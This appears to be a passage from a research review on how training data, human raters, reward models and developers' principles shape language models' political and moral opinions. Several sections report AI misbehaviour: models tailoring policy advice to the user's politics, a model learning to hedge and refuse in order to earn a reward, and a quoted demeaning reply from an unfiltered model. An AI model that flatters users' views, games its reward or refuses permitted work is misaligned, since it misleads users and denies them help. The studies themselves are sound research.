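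The values a model expresses also vary with the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred each model's values once from short decisions and once from longer answers, which had to list 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Tuned models were somewhat more consistent than base models. However, the order of arguments is an imperfect sign of a value's importance, since a model may have learned to open with a certain kind of argument.

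*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect on whom the models blamed. Telling the story from another person's point of view changed the verdicts more, as did asking for the verdict before the explanation. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. Answers to contested questions, such as those about assisted dying, may therefore be among the most sensitive to the question's format.

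Even a stable and accurate match with survey answers can be superficial. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that a representative model should also reproduce how opinions correlate. A model might give the right share of people who favour assisted dying and the right share who attend church, but miss the tendency of churchgoers to oppose assisted dying. The researchers compared two ways of making a model represent each of ten groups. Training it on posts by group members matched answers to individual questions better, while instructing it to play a group member matched the correlations between answers slightly better. Neither method came close to reproducing the correlations found in people's answers.

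Models can also differ from people in their reasons for a moral judgement. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 moral cases in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Models often gave the same verdict as most of the human raters but put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises. Preference datasets record only choices, so they give a model little information about these reasons.

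### Current models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly place chatbots left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarizes several earlier ones. In the largest, 76 percent of 43 models preferred the Democratic side in the 2024 US presidential race. In another, every leading model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements, and Claude Opus 4 came closest to neutral.

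*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-play, which is closer to a conversation than a questionnaire is. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven models averaged between 19 and 39, with GPT at 29, Gemini at 28 and Claude at 25. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not significant. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), other evaluations of Grok conflict. Some place it among the left-leaning majority, and one found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

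If models from different developers lean the same way, the cause could be similar web text, rater pools or instructions. The developers disclose too little about their raters for anyone to tell which.

The political lean also depends a good deal on the task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote on proposals from Swiss referendums. Grok and Mistral's model voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like an aversion to change than an ideology. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in four languages, while the Mistral and Llama models' answers depended heavily on the language. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports and compared the summaries with left- and right-leaning coverage. Gemini's summaries leaned right compared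 with the others and GPT's leaned slightly left, although both models lean left in role-play.

Some models mostly avoid taking sides when nothing forces them to choose. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election without asking for a particular stance. GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 issues. Grok's were mostly supportive of the proposal on 50 and mostly balanced on only 9, while Claude's were mostly supportive on 21 and mostly balanced on 31. Both the left and the right make proposals, so supporting a proposal doesn't by itself show a political leaning. When asked for a supportive text, the models complied 83 to 93 percent of the time on average.

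A model that can argue both sides of a question equally well may not give neutral advice on it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's own position steers its advice on 220 contested questions. All six models tested could argue either side at full strength when asked, with no measurable trace of their own position. But when advising on public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's existing position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict.

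The most compliant model's advice followed the user's politics almost perfectly, but the model's own position was still detectable in its internal activity. A simple classifier using that activity identified this position with 88 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 percent. The researchers then pushed the internal activity of three open models in the direction opposite to this signal, and the advice reversed in two of them.

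## Experiments that change whose views the training data carry

To test raters' influence more directly than by surveying finished chatbots, researchers can train copies of one model on different groups' judgements and keep everything else the same. Goyal and colleagues did this with toxicity classifiers, and others have since applied the idea to language models.

### Group differences in the ratings

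Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using the data from their comparison of ways to combine divided ratings. They took their gender-related prompts from existing safety tests and had an open model without safety filters answer them, sometimes instructing it to reply as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. When asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", the model replied that nobody had guided them or given them the right education.

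Each of the 1,095 American and German participants rated five randomly drawn answers on five scales: toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity, and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's feelings). The table lists every group difference that was statistically significant with the other traits held constant.

| Group | Compared with | Scale | Odds ratio for a higher rating |
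|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

If a woman had a 40 percent chance of agreeing that an answer was toxic, an otherwise similar man would have about a 35 percent chance. Politics and race made no detectable difference to toxicity ratings. The researchers tested 70 such ratios, so chance alone would produce three or four significant ones, but several of the seven they found have p-values around 0.001 or lower.

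Ali and colleagues present the odds ratios as percentages and write that men rated the answers "18% less toxic". The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower for men, a smaller difference than that phrase suggests. Their abstract also states that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9 percent higher than liberals did, but the results give 27 percent for emotional awareness and 27.9 percent for sensitivity. The second error is small, but anyone who quotes the abstract repeats both.

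### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers compared women's and men's ratings of toxicity, and compared ratings of emotional awareness between liberals and conservatives and between White and Black raters. For each comparison, they used DPO to train two copies of a model, one on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all previously modified to refuse less. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

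Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 over the untrained models, so the gap between the liberal and conservative versions is more than half the size of that increase. The gap between the female and male versions is smaller relative to the effect of training, because training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242.

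The differences between rater groups did not detectably carry over from one outcome to the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's. But toxicity training in general raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training for it directly. The group differences may also have carried over but been too small to detect.

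The reason the two versions of a model differed is unclear. Conservative and Black raters gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Ali and colleagues describe each training pair as a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer, so rating every answer more leniently should not affect what a model learns from DPO. Either the groups ranked some answers differently, or the models differed for some reason other than the raters' standards.

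One possible explanation is the sample. The study had 138 Black raters and 208 conservatives, who rated five answers each, so the two comparisons could use at most 690 and 1,040 ratings per group. Participants rated randomly drawn answers, so the two groups' training data also covered different answers. Repeating the experiment with seven models does not solve this problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings and any chance difference between the sets would affect them all. The researchers could have measured the effect of chance by splitting one group at random and training a model on each half, but they did not report such a control.

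The scores also depend on GPT-4o Mini's standard for emotional awareness. In a check of 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85 percent of the time. If its standard is closer to that of White liberals, a model trained on conservatives' ratings would score lower even if conservatives found its answers considerate.

Technical choices mattered at least as much as the choice of raters. Reducing the five-point toxicity ratings to two categories weakened the effect of training by 0.044, slightly more than the difference between women's and men's ratings. When the researchers trained for both outcomes at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

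None of these outcomes is a moral opinion. Participants rated some answers that expressed opposing views about women's place in society, so training may have changed the models' opinions about gender roles. The researchers did not ask the models about those opinions.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, but used survey answers instead of ratings. They took the OpinionQA answers of Democrats and Republicans, of college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and of evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

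The researchers trained the models on half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and kept the other half to test whether training changed answers to new questions. Every training example used the most common answer from one of the two groups. The mixture proportion, p, is the share of examples that used group 1's answer, and they varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The experiment started from three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each went through SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Only the last stage used the uneven mixture, while any earlier stages used equal numbers of examples from the two groups. The researchers then counted how often a trained model's answer matched each group's most common answer:

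agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Amplification measures how far agreement goes beyond the mixture in the training data:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

After SFT on answers that were 60 percent Democratic, Llama gave the Democratic answer to 72 percent of the covered questions on which its answer matched either party's, an agreement score of 0.72. Covered questions are those whose reworded versions were in the training data. Amplification, the gap between the agreement score and the Democratic share of the training answers, was 0.12. When 40 percent of the training answers were Democratic, the agreement score was 0.26 and amplification was 0.14.

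The table averages amplification over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight uneven mixtures from 0.1 to 0.9. The highest possible average is 0.25. A model that reproduced every mixture exactly would score 0, and one whose answers did not change with the mixture would score −0.25.

| Training | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
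| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On the covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and training method. It persisted when the researchers added five times as many general knowledge questions as opinion questions to the SFT data. Opinion questions then made up one sixth of the training examples, probably still a far larger share than in an ordinary preference dataset.

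Part of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only the model's most probable answer. Suppose each of the 25 wordings of a question has a 60 percent chance of being paired with the Democratic answer. That answer will then be the more common one for about 85 percent of the questions. A model that learned the more common answer to every question would have an agreement score of 0.85, even if its answer probabilities matched the training data. When the researchers used the full probabilities, amplification remained for all five training methods but was smaller, especially after SFT.

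Real training also produced a result well below the 98 percent that the theory of sharpening predicts for a 60/40 split when β is 0.1. Liu and colleagues used that β for DPO, and when 60 percent of the answers in the training data were Democratic, Llama's agreement score after SFT and DPO was 0.75.

Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. For this version of the experiment, the SFT and DPO examples included short arguments by GPT-5.4 for each answer. The models still learned whichever opinions were more common in the data, but their agreement with a group rose roughly in line with that group's share of the data.

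### New questions and reversed options

The effect was weaker on the new questions, where agreement moved in the same direction as the mixture but usually by less. Transfer was strongest for party, with an average amplification of −0.03, and nearly as strong for religion. For education, average amplification was −0.15, which amounts to only about 40 percent of a proportional shift. Party opinions likely transfer better because they are correlated across issues. A model trained on Democratic answers about guns can predict the Democratic answer about climate policy, but graduates have no comparable shared position on most subjects.

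A further test casts doubt on whether the models had learned opinions at all. The researchers reversed the order of the options in the covered questions, so that the content of option 1 moved to the last position. In most cases this reversed the effect of training, so models trained on more Democratic answers now agreed less with Democrats. The models had apparently learned which number to choose more than which statement to endorse. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, and weakened it much more after DPO or GRPO than after SFT alone.

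Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary chat models are also sensitive to the order of options, but the problem still affects their results. A habit of choosing certain numbers might explain part of the transfer to new questions. In the religion data, the evangelicals' answer had the higher number in 67 percent of the covered questions. If the new questions are laid out similarly, a model that had only learned to choose high numbers would look more evangelical on them too.

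The experiment did not include free-text answers, so the preferences that these models learned might not appear in a written reply.

### Undoing a learned preference

A developer with a skewed rater pool might hope to correct the model later using a balanced pool. Liu and colleagues tested something similar. They used supervised fine-tuning to create 11 versions of Llama, ranging from one that always agreed with Republicans to one that almost always agreed with Democrats. They then trained each version further on every mixture of the two parties' answers.

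A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture could undo any of the starting preferences. After DPO on a balanced mixture, however, the models stayed close to where they had started, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of answers from the other party. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, four of the 11 versions did not return to equal agreement with any mixture. The number was five for Qwen and eight for OLMo.

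GRPO may fail here because it learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A model that always gives the Republican answer gets nearly the same reward for every answer to a prompt, so it has almost nothing to learn from, whatever the mixture.

The combination of SFT, DPO and GRPO also produced the least amplification in the earlier experiment. A training method can therefore add little bias and still preserve existing bias. If real preference data work the same way, adding balanced ratings at the end of training might do little to correct a skew that entered at the start.

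The order of training also affected how easily the researchers could change a model's answers. They told Llama to ignore the question and output the number of the other party's answer. This reversed 58 percent of answers in models that had been neutral after both of two training stages, but only 2 percent in models that had been Republican after both. The instruction had just as little effect on models that had started out Republican and become Democratic. But halving the changes the last training stage had made to those models' parameters switched 59 percent of their answers back.

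### Transfer through ordinary tasks

Opinions can also pass from one model to another through data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models to reproduce these answers, a technique called distillation.

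The table shows the average gap in agreement between the two models in each pair. A gap of 0.10 means the model on group 1's side scored 10 percentage points higher on agreement than the other model.

| Model | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers | 0.628 | 0.292 |
| OLMo 2 1B, students | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, students | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, students | 0.015 | 0.010 |

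On the covered questions, the students acquired between 2 and 9 percent of their teachers' gap. The students' gaps were small but positive for all three students on all three tests.

Habits of choosing certain numbers may have contributed here too. In the common-sense test, which also has numbered options, teachers answered "1" on 13 to 95 percent of questions, depending on the teacher, although "1" was correct about half the time. A student could copy this habit and apply it to survey questions. This explanation is less likely for the other two tests, because one has lettered options and the other requires a written solution.

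If a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, the older model's raters could slightly influence the new one, even if the data contain only mathematics. But these teacher models had been trained to have strong and opposite preferences, and most of that difference disappeared after a single step.

### Neutral conversations from four countries

Human raters also judge mostly ordinary requests. Their moral opinions can reach a model through such data only if their choices about recipes and e-mails reflect those opinions at least slightly. A small, informal experiment looked for signs of this in the PRISM dataset.

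The experimenters used PRISM participants from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They left out conversations in which participants had been asked to discuss a subject related to values or controversy. They turned each country's scores into about 600 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They used these pairs to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with DPO, and then compared the models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA with public opinion in the four countries.

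The experiment found no effect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models had a similarity of about 0.74 to American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 to Chilean and Mexican opinion. The model trained on British scores even matched Chilean opinion better than the one trained on Chilean scores, by 0.002.

The experimenters also calculated how much closer each model was to opinion in its own country than to opinion in the other three, on average. The American and British models were closer to their own countries by about 0.02, while the Mexican model was further from its own by 0.016 and the Chilean model by 0.033. None of these differences was reliably different from zero. We would also expect this pattern if the raters had no influence, because all four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Mexican and Chilean opinion.

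The American and British models differed slightly in style. Across 290 answers to neutral prompts, the American model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features of style, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. A classifier that used these features to tell the two models apart was right 53 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

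The experiment was too small to rule out an effect in commercial training. With 600 pairs per country, each model trained for only about 110 steps. The pairs were also noisy. An answer counted as preferred if it scored at least two points higher on PRISM's 100-point scale, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that some participants scored identical answers much further apart than that. A larger model trained on more data might pick up a signal that these models missed.

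### From survey answers to a real rater pool

The mixtures in Liu and colleagues' experiment are more extreme than anything a change of raters is likely to produce, because they treat each group as unanimous. The two parties' answers to many of the questions were distributed quite similarly. If 60 percent of Democratic raters and 40 percent of Republican raters prefer answer A to answer B, p can range only from 0.4 in an entirely Republican pool to 0.6 in an entirely Democratic one. Raising the share of Democratic raters from half to 70 percent would move p only from 0.50 to 0.54.

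Training could still amplify such differences enough to matter. In the SFT experiment with Llama, mixtures of 0.4 and 0.6 gave agreement scores of 0.26 and 0.72, so a difference of 20 percentage points in the data became one of 46 points in the answers. The model had seen these questions in 25 wordings, with the options in the same order. Raters who compare two written answers also respond to length, clarity and tone, so their choices would be a weaker signal of their views on the moral question than survey answers are.

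In these experiments, the transfer was stronger when the data expressed the groups' opinions more explicitly. Training on survey answers had a large effect on the model's answers to the same questions and a smaller one on its answers to new questions. Ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness changed those qualities by a few hundredths of a point, and scores from ordinary conversations had no detectable effect on opinions. None of the experiments trained a model on different groups' choices between answers to moral questions and then asked for its opinions in free text. PRISM has some of the data for such a test, since it records participants' religion and includes thousands of conversations about values and controversial subjects.

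## Other sources of a model's moral opinions

The experiments with controlled mixtures of opinions showed that training data can change a model's answers. Raters supply only some of that data. A commercial model also learns from web text, example answers, rules its developer wrote, and tests of factual accuracy. If one of these other sources determines the model's position on assisted dying, using a different group of raters might not change it.

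### Political content in pretraining text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the public datasets used to train three open models. They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for every right |
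|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, demonstrations | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference pairs | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

The sorting probably understates the imbalance, because in a test on news articles that people had labelled, it correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

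The researchers also compared the models' opinions with the text. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided by their total. They had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The models' stances correlated with those in the documents at 0.88, and most base models already showed this relationship before any tuning.

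If the correlation was computed from eight pairs of values, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation also can't prove that the text caused the opinions, because nobody retrained a model on different text. But no rater had judged the base models' answers, so raters' preferences cannot explain the match at that stage.

### Inherited preferences in reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it may start with preferences of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such preferences with a method called exhaustive token search. The method has the reward model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then ranks the tokens by score.

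An earlier search compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues extended the comparison to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. To save computation, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One dictionary lists words about agency, or individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and words about communion, or relationships ("family", "love").

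When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time. The Llama-based models' top ten answers still contained more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

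Results from the second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, are harder to interpret as evidence of values. The Llama-based models ranked authority-related words higher than the Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst. This looks more like a tendency to choose certain words than a sign that the models value authority.

The split between agency and communion also appears in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assign to these words straight after pretraining. For the tuned versions, the researchers compared whole vocabularies. They rearranged the formula for the best model under RLHF to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

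r = β · log(π₂ / π₁) + constant

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the same answer. The researchers weighted each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, so that words neither model would use did not dominate the ranking. The implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings they tested, across models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

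These word preferences are not yet moral opinions. A reward model that gives higher scores to words of agency might also give a higher score to an answer about a patient's right to choose, but the study used only one-word answers and did not test this.

### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed constant. They repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

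There were exceptions. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the other two did not close after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another research group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

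Meta had far more comparisons than this for Llama 2, so a large developer may have enough data to overcome such differences. But only a small part of such a dataset concerns any one moral question, so an inherited leaning on that question could last longer. The two models with different starting points became more alike as they learned from the same choices, which is also evidence that preference data matter.

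A reward model does not reproduce all the human choices it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained on 160,800 of Anthropic's published comparisons, among other data. The model gave the higher score to the answer the rater had rejected in 26 percent of those pairs, compared with 43 percent for an earlier version that had not yet been trained on them.

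The comparisons had still changed what the model rewarded. With other features held constant, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before this training and 2.09 points higher after it. Some of the remaining disagreements between the reward model and the raters could be the raters' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, agreed with the raters in only 34 percent of the cases where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training. But the two models could also share preferences that the raters did not have.

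### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning may settle a model's opinions before preference training begins. To find out when opinions change, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout their training. They asked each copy 550 questions drawn from PRISM conversations, 50 on each of 11 subjects such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the subject, opposing it or taking no side.

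The researchers fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of this change happened in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

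These changes resemble the stances in the datasets. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced the answers in WildChat, and text-davinci-003 produced those in Alpaca, so human raters wrote neither set. OpenAI's raters may still have had an indirect influence through text-davinci-003, and for InstructGPT they wrote the demonstrations themselves. Evidence that demonstrations matter more than comparisons is therefore a reason to examine the demonstrations raters wrote instead of the comparisons they made.

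### Small shifts in ordinary preference training

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on standard preference data using DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference), and PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF). They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Their results for the UltraFeedback dataset are less clear. The table gives the change in the share of supportive answers, in percentage points.

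| Subject | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Action on climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

A 27-point shift is not minimal, and it is larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration that the researchers cite as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. The DPO column also doesn't show all the changes, because opposition rose by 10 points on both immigration and climate action.

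A language model rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so these shifts are effects of AI feedback, not of human raters' choices. When the researchers used Anthropic's comparisons, which came from people, stances on abortion stayed close to where SFT had left them under all three methods. This result is better evidence for their conclusion, at least for human raters.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the stability to the content of the preference pairs. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about assisted dying are neutral, a rater's choice between them carries almost no information about the rater's view of assisted dying. The same point applies to OLMo 3's preference data, which contain 4.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. DPO learns from the difference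 between the two answers in a pair, and those answers may not differ politically.

### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt disagreed. They had a large Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a position and once against it. They then trained some models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and others with the opposing answers marked instead. The table shows the results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of answers that took the preferred side.

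| Preferred side | Subject | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Support | Immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Opposition | Abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Opposition | Immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |

DPO can reverse or create a moral opinion that a model expresses in free text. The researchers write that DPO moves a model only part of the way when the preferred side conflicts with what SFT taught it. That fits the immigration result but not the abortion result, where opposition rose by 90 points.

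PPO changed very little here, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO shifted some stances by up to 54 points, but the paper reports identical shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

This experiment is the most favourable case for raters' influence, because every pair set one side against the other and every label agreed. A real rater pool would split on many of these questions, and few of its pairs would offer such a clear choice. The raters' demographics could affect a model's opinion of assisted dying only through pairs whose answers differ on that subject.

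### Screening and instructions

Developers also choose raters for their judgement and tell them what to value. OpenAI tested candidate raters for InstructGPT on prompts and answers that its researchers had already labelled. It measured how often candidates flagged the same text as sensitive and ranked answers in the same order as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement on each. It also scored the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

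Such a test could exclude people whose moral views differ from the researchers', but only if it contains enough contested moral questions. A candidate who disagreed about every moral question would still pass if those questions made up less than a quarter of the test. The selected raters also agreed with each other less often than a group from the same vendors whom OpenAI had not screened, choosing the same answer about 73 percent of the time compared with 77 percent.

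OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of raters in the excluded group 69.6 percent of the time. The raters were thus largely interchangeable, though dividing them by religion or nationality might have produced a larger drop.

OpenAI gave the raters written instructions on how to weigh competing aims. It told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and to do the reverse in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting uncertainty, and its researchers suspected that this instruction was partly why the model hedged so much. An evasive answer on assisted dying could therefore come from that instruction even if every rater had a firm view.

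Moral questions were rare in the data. About 1.1 percent of the prompts for training the reward model asked for a moral judgement, as did 0.3 percent of the prompts for demonstrations. If these shares apply to the full datasets, the reward model data had roughly 365 such prompts and the demonstration data had 38. Each reward model prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs of responses to compare, so raters would have made roughly 2,200 to 13,000 comparisons on explicit moral questions. Their views could also have entered through the roughly 8 percent of prompts that asked for opinionated content, and through word choice in ordinary requests.

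### Written principles and AI judges

When a language model replaces human raters, somebody has to decide what it should prefer. In Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method from 2022, the model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, and the rewritten answers became demonstrations for SFT. The model then compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, while people continued to judge helpfulness. A constitution can therefore affect both SFT and preference training.

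Developers have since written more explicit rules about politics. In 2025 Meta said it wanted Llama to be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", because leading models had historically leaned left. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should by default not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. A model that follows such a rule may decline to take a position on assisted dying, whatever its raters believe.

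A reward based on a principle needs careful design because a model can earn it in unintended ways. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method that uses AI judges to reward a model for treating pairs of political prompts alike. Rewarding only equal tone led the model to hedge and refuse, while rewarding only helpfulness led it to adopt whatever stance the prompt requested. The method combines the two rewards to discourage both behaviors.

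The AI judge's own preferences can also influence a model's moral opinions. UltraFeedback's judge scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and none of these criteria settles whether assisted dying should be legal. On such questions, the judge's pretraining and earlier tuning can determine its scores. As more decisions are based on written principles, the views of the staff who write them matter more relative to those of contractors.

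### Truthfulness and political lean

Training for accuracy might also produce political opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) began with three open reward models trained on standard preference data. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, such as whether the law should require paid family leave or leave it to employers. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was largest for UltraRM, whose training data included AI feedback.

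The researchers then trained new reward models on facts and falsehoods instead of preferences. A true statement might be that the British Museum is in London, and a false one that the Danube is Africa's longest river. They removed the few examples with political content, then trained a model for each combination of three Pythia sizes and four datasets. Eleven of the 12 models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

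Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained well to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that it is a mistake to call this a bias. In Hagendorff's view, liberals emphasize avoiding harm and treating people fairly, while developers' principles leave out conservative concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty also requires following the scientific evidence, which the far right more often rejects on climate change and vaccines.

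The argument is strongest on factual disputes, but the results by topic do not fit it well. In Fulay and colleagues' regression for the truth-trained models, left-leaning statements scored 0.07 points higher on climate change and 0.23 higher on labour unions, where there is much less scientific consensus. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxes. Avoiding harm doesn't settle every moral question either. In the debate over assisted dying, supporters want to prevent suffering and opponents want to protect people who might feel pressure to die.

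Fulay and colleagues tested whether the lean arose because true and left-leaning statements share stylistic features, such as fewer negations. A simple model that used only short runs of words showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result. The researchers also warn that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth, and that statements written by GPT-3.5 may have their own biases. In an MIT News article about the research, the computer scientist Yoon Kim suggests that language models store different concepts in an entangled way, so training for one purpose can have unintended effects on another.

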